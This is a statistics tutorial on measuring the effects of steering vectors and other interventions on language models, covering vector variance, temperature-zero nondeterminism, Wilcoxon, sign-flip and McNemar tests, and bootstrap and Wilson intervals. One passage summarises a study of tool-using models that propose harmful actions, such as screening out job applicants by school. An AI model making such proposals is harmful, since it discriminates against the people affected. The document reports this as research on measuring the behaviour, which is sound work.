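A claim about a method of fitting vectors needs a third part in the formula. Let *v* be the standard deviation of the true effect from one fitted vector to another, and *m* the number of vectors. If the researcher tests all of them on the same prompts:

variance of the effect = *v*²/*m* + *w*²/*n* + 2*s*²/(*nK*)

*K* is the total number of generations per prompt and condition across all vectors. The formula leaves out any tendency for particular vectors to work better on particular prompts. It also applies to retrained models, with *m* as the number of training seeds.

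Adding prompts or generations does not reduce *v*²/*m*. In the earlier invented example, the effects of the five vectors had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and each effect had a standard error of 3 points, so *v* is about √(7.9² − 3²), or 7.3 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error of the average effect would be 3.3 points with five vectors and 4.2 with three. The *t* distribution also raises the threshold for detection when there are so few observations. The researcher could reliably detect an average effect of about 12 points with five vectors, but only one of over 20 points with three. Detecting an average effect of 5 points would take about 19 vectors.

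Measurements of training noise show that *v* can be large or small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tests the models on a fixed benchmark, with the models always choosing the most probable token. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the error that researchers usually quote. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, three training runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, similar to the noise from sampling answers. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark they differed significantly more often than chance would predict, and on another less often.

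A new seed may also leave some sources of variation unchanged. The training runs in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) had different starting weights but saw the data in the same order, so the paper describes its standard deviations as a lower bound. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) studied whether a model picks up another model's preferences, such as a favourite animal, from unrelated data like number sequences. It used five training seeds for each preference, all with the same 10,000 examples, so its intervals cover variation from retraining on those examples but not from drawing new examples from the same source.

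### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one, but as the first section explained, changes in batch size can still alter the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. With software that adds numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout, but in a separate speed test this software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

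Small differences can have large consequences in long tasks. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' software tasks, two runs at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens and then differed by a few words, and only one run solved the task. The standard deviation between runs was never lower at temperature zero than at the recommended temperature, and was sometimes higher. Changing the temperature also changed the average score, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

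Automated judges are more consistent at temperature zero, but some of their verdicts still change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

Temperature zero eliminates variation between runs more reliably on machines that the researcher controls. In *Instability Floors* (2026), it did so for three of four models on local machines, but not for a model on an outside company's server. A fixed seed can also eliminate this variation at higher temperatures. *CoRun* (2026), a system for repeatable text generation, used a fixed seed at temperature 0.6 and generated the same short answers whether the model processed each prompt alone or in a batch of 32.

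Repeatable answers can still give a misleading estimate of the effect. Suppose steering raises the chance of a good one-word answer from 45% to 55% on one prompt and from 60% to 90% on another. The average effect at normal temperature is 20 points. At temperature zero, the first answer switches from bad to good and the second stays good, so the measured average effect is 50 points. Temperature zero reduces *s*² to zero, but it increases *w* by exaggerating the difference between the prompts. Miller shows the same problem for a single score, with an example in which the chances of a correct answer are uniformly distributed and temperature zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

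He advises against changing the temperature unless the researcher wants to study behaviour at the new temperature. If the answer is a single token, she can instead read its probability directly from the model, which removes the generation noise without changing the effect.

Using a fixed seed hides noise when the result depends on the seed. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes a search procedure that uses a language model to solve 120 tasks, given a randomly drawn starting set. The number of solved tasks had a standard deviation of 0.19 across four runs from the same starting set and 2.24 across three runs from new sets. An error bar based on the fixed set would therefore have been more than ten times too small. To cancel much of this variation, the study compared methods on the same starting sets, and it repeated the comparison on several sets.

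Matching seeds may cancel less noise in a steering experiment, because once steering changes one token, the steered and unsteered texts can diverge even if the model uses the same random numbers for both.

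## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test and its alternatives

A study that treats fitted vectors or training seeds as its units often has fewer than a dozen paired differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a common choice for such data because it does not assume that the differences are normally distributed.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example refits her steering vector eight times, each time from new training pairs, and tests each vector on its own set of new prompts. For each vector, she subtracts the unsteered rate of good answers from the steered rate. The eight differences, in percentage points, are 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, −3, 2 and −1.

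### The test step by step

She first ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs:

| Difference | −1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The two negative differences have ranks 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The positive ranks add up to 32. If there were no effect, each sum would average 18.

To get a p-value, she keeps the ranks and considers every way of attaching plus and minus signs to them. If steering has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. In seven of them, the negative ranks add up to 4 or less: one pattern has no negative ranks, four have a single negative rank (1, 2, 3 or 4), and two have a pair (1 and 2, or 1 and 3). In another seven, the positive ranks add up to 4 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 14/256,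 or 0.055.

### Why a t-test gives 0.043

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with Student's *t* distribution. Here the average is 4.4 points and the standard error is 1.8, which gives *t* = 2.47 and p = 0.043.

The Wilcoxon test calculates its p-value by counting patterns of positive and negative signs among the ranked differences, so only certain p-values are possible. With eight untied differences, the two-sided p-values closest to 0.05 are 0.039 and 0.055. The t-test's p-value can vary continuously because the test assumes that the differences come from a normal distribution.

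Neither p-value is enough to establish whether the method works. If the vector with a difference of −1 had scored +1, the Wilcoxon p-value would have been 0.039 and the t-test's 0.028. Each effect in the earlier five-vector example had a standard error of 3 points, so a 2-point change like this could easily be noise. Both tests give moderate evidence for an average effect of about 4 points, and the t-test's 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 8.6. The researcher should choose the test before she sees the results, because picking the smaller of two p-values raises the chance of a false positive.

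Outliers can make the two tests' p-values differ much more. If the best vector had improved the rate by 40 points instead of 12, the average effect would have risen to 7.9 points. The t-test's p-value would also have risen, to 0.14, because the outlier increases the standard error by a larger factor than the average. The Wilcoxon p-value would have stayed at 0.055, since the largest difference has rank 8 either way.

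### Assumptions and what the test measures

The signed-rank test assumes that the pairs are independent and that the differences are symmetric about zero under the null hypothesis. If several pairs share a prompt family or a training seed, the researcher should first average the differences within each family or seed.

If the intervention does nothing, the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, because the steered and unsteered scores are interchangeable and swapping them only reverses the sign of the difference. Symmetry is not guaranteed when the intervention has effects that average to zero. Suppose a vector lowers the rate of good answers by 5 points on 80 prompts and raises it by 20 points on 20 others. The average effect is zero, but the 80 small losses have a rank sum of 3,240, compared with 1,810 for the 20 large gains, and the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value below 0.01.

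The test is sensitive to a typical shift called the pseudomedian, not to the mean. To estimate the pseudomedian, we average every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and find the median of those averages. The eight vectors give 36 averages, with a median of 4.5 points. Four of the averages are negative (−3, −2, −1 and −0.5), and this count equals the sum of the negative ranks when there are no ties or zeros. For a symmetric distribution, the pseudomedian equals the mean. In the example with 100 prompts, the pseudomedian is −5, although the mean is zero.

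The same averages give a confidence interval that matches the test. With eight pairs, the 96% interval runs from the fourth-smallest average to the fourth-largest, here −0.5 to 9.0 points. It includes zero, as it should with a p-value of 0.055.

### When the test and the mean disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, warn that a Wilcoxon result and a confidence interval for the mean can support different conclusions because they estimate different quantities. They compared teams of five language-model agents searching for formulas to fit scientific data. Each point on their scale is a tenfold reduction in error.

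In one comparison on 41 problems, agents either worked alone or communicated through a central agent. Communication lowered the average score by 0.57 points, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −1.56 to +0.40, but the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.03 after correction for multiple comparisons. The communicating team did worse on 14 problems, better on 3 and the same on 24. The test excluded the 24 ties, and most of the remaining 17 differences were losses. The mean included the ties as zeros and depended on the size of each gain and loss.

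The interval can also exclude zero when the Wilcoxon test finds no significant difference. In another comparison, each agent saw the latest answer of the agent before it, and the team returned the last formula. The average gain over independent agents was 1.61 points, with an interval from 0.18 to 4.21, but the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value was 0.17. The team won on 49 problems and lost on 45, and its median gain was practically zero, so a minority of large gains probably produced the high average.

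Shi and colleagues report both but treat the mean as the primary result. This also suits intervention studies, because the effect is a difference between averages. A significant Wilcoxon test alone does not show that the average effect differs from zero.

### Ties, zeros and software settings

If two differences have the same size, each gets the average of the ranks they would have occupied. Two differences tied for ranks 3 and 4 both get 3.5.

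Analysts usually drop differences of exactly zero, which reduces the sample size. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) compares a compression algorithm with several rivals on ten datasets. The algorithm beat two rivals on all ten, giving p = 0.0020. Against each of two others, it won on nine datasets and tied on one, and dropping the tie raised the p-value to 0.0039. Pratt's variant ranks the zeros along with the other differences but leaves them out of the rank sums, so the remaining differences keep higher ranks.

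Many zeros are normal when scores are coarse. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) used the Wilcoxon test to compare ratings from 1 to 5 on 585 questions. Every difference lies between −4 and 4, so most of them must be tied. The Wilcoxon test ranks differences, so it treats an improvement from 1 to 3 as equal to one from 3 to 5. This assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, which nobody knows, and ranks are often recommended for ratings to avoid that assumption. The sign test does avoid it by counting only how many differences are positive, but it discards a lot of information. For the eight vectors, six of which helped, it gives p = 0.29.

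The p-value also depends on software settings. For larger samples, programs often replace the exact count with a normal approximation. For the eight differences, the exact p-value is 0.055, while the approximation gives a value just below 0.05, or 0.059 with the usual correction for discreteness. Shi and colleagues found that the statistics library SciPy can use a different method depending on whether the data contain zeros. Removing the zeros beforehand, instead of letting SciPy drop them, changed one of their p-values by a factor of seven but none of their conclusions. With few pairs, researchers should request the exact calculation and report how they handled zeros.

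### The smallest possible p-value

The test gives its smallest p-value when all the differences have the same sign. Only two of the 2ⁿ possible sign patterns for n pairs are that extreme, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ, however large the effect is. With five pairs the minimum is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level.

In a study with many comparisons, the smallest p-value the test can produce must be even lower, because Holm's correction, which a later section explains, requires the smallest of *m* p-values to be at most 0.05/*m*.

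| Pairs | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most tests in which any result can pass Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | None |
| 6 | 0.0313 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0156 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.0010 | 51 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 102 |

Ten tests therefore need at least nine pairs, and the 60 configurations of the invented screen would need at least twelve refitted vectors each. With twelve, the smallest of the 60 p-values can pass the correction only if all twelve differences have the same sign. If 90% of refitted vectors improve the model's answers, all twelve will do so only 28% of the time.

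Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, ran into this limit with software agents that assign electric cars to charging stations. They compared two versions of the training set-up on seven paired seeds, using 24 Wilcoxon tests, and none was significant after Holm's correction. With seven seeds, none could have been significant, because the smallest possible p-value was 0.0156 and the correction required 0.0021, which takes at least ten seeds to reach. They therefore treat the result as insufficient evidence of an effect, not as evidence of no effect.

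*GraphNetz* (2026), a framework for comparing neural networks that process graphs, recommends the Wilcoxon test as the default for small samples. Four models give six pairwise comparisons, and with five seeds the test's corrected p-value cannot be lower than 0.375. With ten seeds, the Wilcoxon test and the t-test agreed on all 18 comparisons in the paper's demonstration.

The t-test has no such minimum p-value. For the five vectors in the earlier example, which all had positive effects, it gives p = 0.035, while the Wilcoxon test gives 0.0625. With so few vectors, the t-test may be the only practical option. Its extra power comes from assuming normality, which five observations are far too few to check.

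### A preregistered test with five pairs

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, preregistered the Wilcoxon test on five paired seeds with a threshold of 0.05. Cacioli trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children, with five seeds for each of nine combinations of model size and training length. Children tend to assume that an unfamiliar word refers to an object they have no name for, and the models sometimes seemed to do the same. Cacioli predicted that the models would do so at least as often when the prompt mentioned no familiar object to rule out, which would mean that they were not reasoning by elimination.

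The test gave p = 0.0312 for all nine combinations, which the paper describes as the minimum for five pairs. That minimum, 1/32, applies to a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The two-sided minimum is 2/32, so the test must have been one-sided, although the paper doesn't specify this for the Wilcoxon test as it does for another of its tests.

A one-sided test was reasonable because the preregistration stated the direction before the main models existed. The result also doesn't depend heavily on that choice, since all 45 models showed an effect in the predicted direction. But a single seed with the opposite result would have been enough to fail the preregistered criterion, which required all nine combinations to be significant. The lowest possible one-sided p-value for that seed's combination would have been 0.0625.

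For the eight steering vectors, a one-sided test would give p = 0.027. The researcher could use that p-value only if she had predicted an improvement in advance and would treat any harm, however large, as a failure to find an effect. Steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect, so a two-sided test is usually safer.

### The sign-flip permutation test

The sign-flip test uses the same patterns of signs as the exact Wilcoxon test but calculates the average difference for each, without ranking anything. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the formula:

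p = (number of sign patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average) / 2ⁿ

For the eight vectors, 14 of the 256 patterns qualify, so p is again 0.055. The two tests agree because the four smallest differences, 1, 2, 3 and 4, happen to equal their ranks. The t-test uses the same average but gives 0.043, so the gap comes from its assumption of normality rather than from the Wilcoxon test's use of ranks.

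According to *Multiple testing* (2026), Ronald Fisher introduced this method in 1935 with Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. Darwin's 15 pairs give 32,768 sign patterns, which a computer can list instantly. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* lists every pattern for up to 20 coding tasks and draws 100,000 at random for 36 tasks. Nadaf used 10,000 random draws on the differences for each prompt cluster and counted the observed pattern as one more, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/10,001 rather than zero. With only 1,000 draws it would be 1/1,001, too high for any of 60 tests to pass Holm's correction, even with thousands of pairs.

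*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that, when every pattern of signs is equally likely under the null hypothesis, the full test keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of pairs. The smallest possible p-value with n pairs is again 2/2ⁿ. Ties and zeros need no special treatment.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the sign-flip test in a steering experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They steered a 32-billion-parameter model towards or away from events that change relationships between characters, and compared 100 stories per condition with unsteered stories from the same seeds. At the second-highest strength, steering towards such events raised their share by 17 percentage points and steering away lowered it by 24, with corrected p-values below 0.001. All the stories used the prompt "Write a long story", and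 all the steering used a single direction derived from the model's activations. The 100 pairs therefore repeat only the generation step, so the p-values do not account for variation across prompts or refitted directions.

For most intervention studies, the sign-flip test is the better default because it uses the average difference and doesn't assume normality. In large samples, it also works well as a test of the mean when the differences are skewed. In the example with 80 small losses and 20 large gains, it gives p = 1 because the average is zero. The Wilcoxon test is preferable when a few extreme values would dominate the average and the researcher cares about the typical unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* reports the Wilcoxon test as a check on the sign-flip result.

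### McNemar's exact test for yes/no outcomes

If each prompt gets one answer per condition, scored as good or bad, every difference is −1, 0 or +1. The non-zero differences all have the same size, so ranking them adds nothing. The exact Wilcoxon test and the sign-flip test both become McNemar's exact test, which uses only the prompts where the two scores differ. If steering turns *b* bad answers good and *c* good answers bad, the p-value is twice the probability of getting min(*b*, *c*) or fewer heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, capped at 1.

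*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 tasks. A new method fixes eight failures, causes one and leaves the other 11 results unchanged. The p-value is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.039.

The same improvement can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed. Suppose that in the invented screen, 20 of 40 answers are good without steering and 26 of 40 are good with it. The p-value is 0.031 if steering fixed six answers and spoiled none, but 0.21 if it fixed 11 and spoiled five. The researcher can tell these cases apart only if she keeps the results for each prompt. Keeping the pairs can also reduce the number of items a study needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that in 40 comparisons of language models, McNemar's test needed fewer items than Miller's formula for unpaired data, by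 a median factor of 2.15.

The smallest possible p-value now depends on the number of changed answers. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares automated judges with humans on at most eight audio clips at a time. Splits of eight to nil were significant, but splits of five to nil were not (p = 0.0625). In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants with 114 paired comparisons, the median number of changed outcomes was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. The study used the exact test because resampling all the items can make a few changes in the same direction look too reliable.

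*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common rule of using the exact test when fewer than 25 outcomes change and a chi-square approximation otherwise. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too conservative and favour a version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. This lowers the p-value from 0.039 to 0.021 for eight fixes and one failure, and from 0.0625 to 0.031 for five fixes and no failures. The mid-p test has more power, but it does not guarantee a false positive rate below 5%.

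McNemar's test detects only a net change. If a steering vector fixes 15 answers and spoils 15 others, p is 1, even if both effects are real. *Instability Floors* confirms in simulations that the test almost never detects effects that alternate in direction from case to case. Counting all 30 changed answers doesn't solve the problem, because randomly sampled answers also change without steering. To distinguish real effects in opposite directions from noise, the researcher needs several generations per prompt.

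Once she averages those generations, the outcome is no longer a yes or no. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) averages three runs per programming task, so each task scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it therefore switches from McNemar's test to the Wilcoxon test. The sign-flip test would also work. Entering each generation as a separate pair in McNemar's test would be pseudoreplication.

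## Bootstrap confidence intervals

A p-value does not show how large an effect might be. A confidence interval does, and the bootstrap can produce one without a formula for the standard error. It treats the observed units as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them to see how much the estimate varies. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw as many units as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all.
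2. Recalculate the effect from the drawn units.
3. Repeat both steps about 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recalculated effects as the limits of the 95% interval.

In the invented example, the eight refitted steering vectors changed the rate of good answers by 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, −3, 2 and −1 percentage points, an average of 4.4. One resample might contain 12, 12, 7, 5, 4, 4, −3 and −1, which average 5.0. The bootstrap interval is roughly 1.1 to 7.6 points, while the t interval is 0.2 to 8.6. Only about 0.4% of the resamples have an average of zero or less, so the bootstrap makes the evidence look much stronger than the Wilcoxon p-value of 0.055 does.

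### Why the interval is too narrow with few units

The bootstrap interval is about 22% narrower than the *t* interval, for two reasons. First, its standard error is 1.66 points instead of 1.77. The resamples vary around the observed average, which lies closer to the data than the true average does. The usual standard error corrects for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, but the bootstrap doesn't. Second, the bootstrap limits lie about 1.96 standard errors from the average. The *t* interval uses 2.36 because eight units give only a rough estimate of the spread.

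If the units come from a normal distribution, these two errors have the following approximate effect:

| Units | Width of the bootstrap interval ÷ width of the t interval | How often a "95%" bootstrap interval contains the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 89% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 93% |
| 50 | 0.97 | 94% |

Drawing more resamples does not help, because even the full set of 16.8 million possible resamples (8⁸) contains only the same eight vectors. With 10,000 resamples, each limit already moves by only about 0.04 points, typically, when the researcher reruns the bootstrap on those vectors. For so few units, the t interval is usually the better choice.

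### The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap

The percentile method always uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, even when the resampled effects are skewed or off-centre. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, adjusts which percentiles to use. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, give the formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron published in 1987:

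percentile to use = Φ[*z*₀ + (*z*₀ + *z*) / (1 − *a*(*z*₀ + *z*))]

Here *z* is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile of the normal distribution. If *z*₀ and *a* are both zero, the formula returns the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The bias correction, *z*₀, depends on the share of resampled effects that fall below the original estimate. If the share is 50%, *z*₀ is zero. If it is 60%, the resamples tend to underestimate the original effect, so *z*₀ is 0.25 and both limits move up.

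The acceleration, *a*, accounts for a standard error that changes with the size of the true effect, as it often does in skewed data. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing language models, estimates *a* with the jackknife, which leaves out each unit in turn and recalculates the result. For an average, the estimate is the skewness of the units divided by 6√*n*.

The eight differences are almost symmetric, so BCa hardly changes their interval. If the best vector had improved the rate by 40 points instead of 12, the percentile interval would run from roughly 1 to 18 points. BCa would use about the 7th and 99.7th percentiles, giving an interval of roughly 2 to 22. The longer upper side makes sense if vectors occasionally have very large effects. But almost all of the skewness comes from one vector, and the correction moves the lower limit further from zero. The t interval for the same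 data runs from −3.5 to 19.2, which includes zero. BCa corrects for skewness and bias, but it can't make up for having only eight units.

### Paired and cluster versions

For a paired comparison, the researcher resamples prompts and keeps each prompt's steered and unsteered scores together. Suppose that in the invented screen of 40 prompts, steering turns six bad answers good and no good answers bad. Resampling the pairs gives an interval for the effect from 5 to 27.5 points. If she resampled the steered and unsteered answers separately, the interval would be roughly −7 to 37 points, because the resamples would no longer reflect that 34 answers stayed the same.

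The cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters, such as prompt families, along with everything measured on them. Also resampling the generations within each prompt would count generation noise twice, because that noise already contributes to the variation between the prompts' averages.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used both versions together. They studied language models that can operate software tools and sometimes propose harmful actions, such as filtering out job applicants who went to public schools. They added a direction to the model's activations to make such proposals more common, or subtracted it to make them rarer. They tested 40 scenarios, grouped into 19 families, in five languages with four seeds per language, which gave 800 responses per condition. For each of 10,000 resamples, they drew 19 families and kept all of each family's languages, seeds and conditions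 together.

Adding the direction to Llama-3.1-8B raised the rate of harmful proposals by 19.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 34.5. Treating all the responses as independent, even without pairing them, would have given an interval from about 15 to 24, roughly a third as wide. Subtracting the direction on another set of prompts lowered the rate by 26.5 points, with an interval from 20.4 to 31.6.

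The study also reports wider intervals to allow for its 18 main comparisons on the smaller models. Each has a nominal confidence level of 99.7%, so its limits lie near the 14th-lowest and 14th-highest of the 10,000 resampled effects. The number of resamples matters more for these intervals, because with only 1,000 resamples each limit would depend on the one or two most extreme values.

With 19 families, even these wider intervals are probably too narrow. If the families were equally large and their average effects normally distributed, such an interval would miss the true effect about 0.9% of the time instead of the intended 0.28%. This makes little difference to the two Llama results above. But for Ministral-3-8B, the adjusted interval for one reduction runs from 0.2 to 12.3 points, and a t interval at the same level would probably include zero.

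### Measured coverage in small evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues, who argue against using the normal approximation in small evaluations, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong answers. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times.

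In the small data sets, intervals from both the normal approximation and the percentile bootstrap contained the true accuracy much less often than their stated confidence levels, although the bootstrap used 10,000 resamples. Even with 100 answers, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time.

Part of the problem comes from data sets in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero and every bootstrap resample is identical, so both intervals shrink to a single point. When the true accuracy is uniformly distributed, every possible number of right answers is equally likely. With ten questions, two of the 11 possible counts (0 and 10) produce these single-point intervals, so neither method's interval can contain the true accuracy more than 9/11, or 82%, of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width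 intervals in real results from tests with 15 and 20 questions.

For yes/no outcomes, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. In their simulation, both came close to the stated coverage at every sample size. The Bayesian interval's average coverage was bound to be right, because the method assumes before seeing the data that all accuracies are equally likely, and the simulation generated them that way. In simulations that did not match this assumption, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

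*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measured confidence interval coverage at fixed success rates. With fewer than 50 observations and a success rate of 80% or more, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was erratic and routinely below 95%. BCa reliably reached 95% coverage with more than 50 observations and a success rate below 90%.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals for small counts

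The ordinary interval calculates one standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead considers every possible true rate *θ* and calculates the standard error that *θ* would imply, √[*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*]. It keeps each *θ* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate *p*. Solving for the limits gives:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

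For the invented configuration with 26 good answers out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 49.5% to 77.9%. It includes 50%, which is consistent with the exact p-value of 0.08, while the ordinary interval starts just above 50%, at 50.2%.

The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform distribution over all possible rates and updates it with the data. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the interval's limits. If the uniform starting distribution is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between them.

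Suppose none of 40 steered answers in the invented example is harmful. The ordinary formula and the bootstrap both give an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 8.8%, and the Bayesian one from 0.1% to 8.6%. The 40 answers are therefore compatible with a model that gives a harmful answer to about one prompt in 12.

The choice of unit matters here too. Without steering, Qwen3.5-9B made no harmful proposals in the 800 responses to one set of prompts in *PRISM*. Bonás and colleagues warn that an interval of zero width does not mean zero risk. If all 800 responses were independent, the upper Wilson limit would be 0.5%, but they came from only 19 families. With zero out of 19, the upper limit is 17% for the share of such families in which the model would make at least one harmful proposal under the same test.

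An intervention effect is a difference between two rates, so a Wilson interval for each rate is not enough. For paired yes/no scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that allows the two conditions to be correlated. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that a simpler method from Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. The Bonett-Price method adds two artificial prompts to the data, one that steering fixes and one that steering spoils, then applies the ordinary formula for a paired difference. If steering fixes six of 40 answers and spoils none, the interval runs from 1.8 to 26.8 percentage points.

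Arawjo tested the methods on simulated data and samples from real benchmarks. On paired yes/no data, none of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap reached 95% on continuous scores and ratings, but it became too conservative as samples grew. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. By the software's standard, eight fitted vectors are too few for any interval, but a t interval still gives some idea of the uncertainty if their effects are roughly normal.

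### What an interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval covers only the variation between the units that the researcher resamples. Bonás and colleagues point out that their intervals keep the directions, layers, strengths and judge's labels fixed. The intervals therefore leave out uncertainty from fitting the directions, selecting the settings and errors by the judge.

The estimated effect depended heavily on the judge. In Llama-3.1-70B, subtracting a direction transferred from a smaller model lowered the rate of harmful proposals by 35 percentage points using the main judge's labels, with an interval from 23 to 47. Across several judges on this model, the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points, and the smallest estimate is well below the main judge's interval. Two of the judges gave different labels to 59% of the 952 responses that contained a possible harmful action, and no humans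 checked the labels.

If humans grade a random sample of the answers, the researcher can correct for the judge's errors and include them in the interval. Arawjo uses a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

corrected effect = effect according to the judge on all prompts + average of (human effect − judge effect) on the prompts that humans graded

The second term estimates the judge's bias, and the sampling error of that estimate widens the interval. This correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90 when uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives. A judge can agree closely with humans overall and still favour one condition slightly, and a large sample will make that small bias statistically significant.

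The choice of layer in *PRISM* was also uncertain. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer at which a simple classifier best predicted harmful proposals. For Qwen3.5-9B, the data for this choice contained only two harmful responses, both from one of the 11 families. When the researchers resampled the families, 3,491 of 10,000 resamples contained no harmful response, so they could not calculate the classifier's score for those resamples. The remaining resamples all included the family with the harmful responses, so a narrow interval based on them is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on other families.

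In principle, the bootstrap can include fitting and selection. For each resample of the training pairs, the researcher would refit the vector, choose the layer and strength again and test the result. This takes a lot of compute because each refitted vector needs new generations, whereas resampling existing scores takes seconds. It is usually more practical to refit the vector a dozen times and treat each refitted vector as one unit of analysis. Some researchers have resampled the data used to find whole circuits, as described in a later section.

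The intervals also assume that the researcher did not use the results to decide when to stop collecting data. A later section covers intervals that remain valid when she checks results as they arrive.

### BCa intervals and corrected Wilcoxon tests

Jaaouine and King compared BCa intervals with Wilcoxon tests in a pilot study of prompts, not of changes inside a model. They asked six language models to summarise eight scientific abstracts, using a basic prompt and six alternatives. Each alternative had 48 paired differences from the basic prompt, one for each combination of abstract and model. They used several measures of how closely the summary matched the original text, which gave 60 comparisons.

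Jaaouine and King calculated a 95% BCa interval for the median difference in each comparison and ran a Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction, which the next section explains. Every comparison that was significant in the corrected Wilcoxon test was also significant by its BCa interval, but 30% of the significant comparisons were significant only by BCa. The researchers took this as a sign that the corrected tests had kept them from overestimating significance.

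That 30% reflects both the difference between the methods and the correction for multiple comparisons, which the study applied to the Wilcoxon tests but not to the BCa intervals. If none of the 60 prompt changes had any effect, about three of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. Under Holm's correction over 60 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0008 to be significant. A comparison with a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.01 could therefore lose its significance through the correction alone, even if both methods indicated equally strong evidence. Separating the two effects would require the uncorrected Wilcoxon results or BCa intervals with a matching correction, and the study reports neither.

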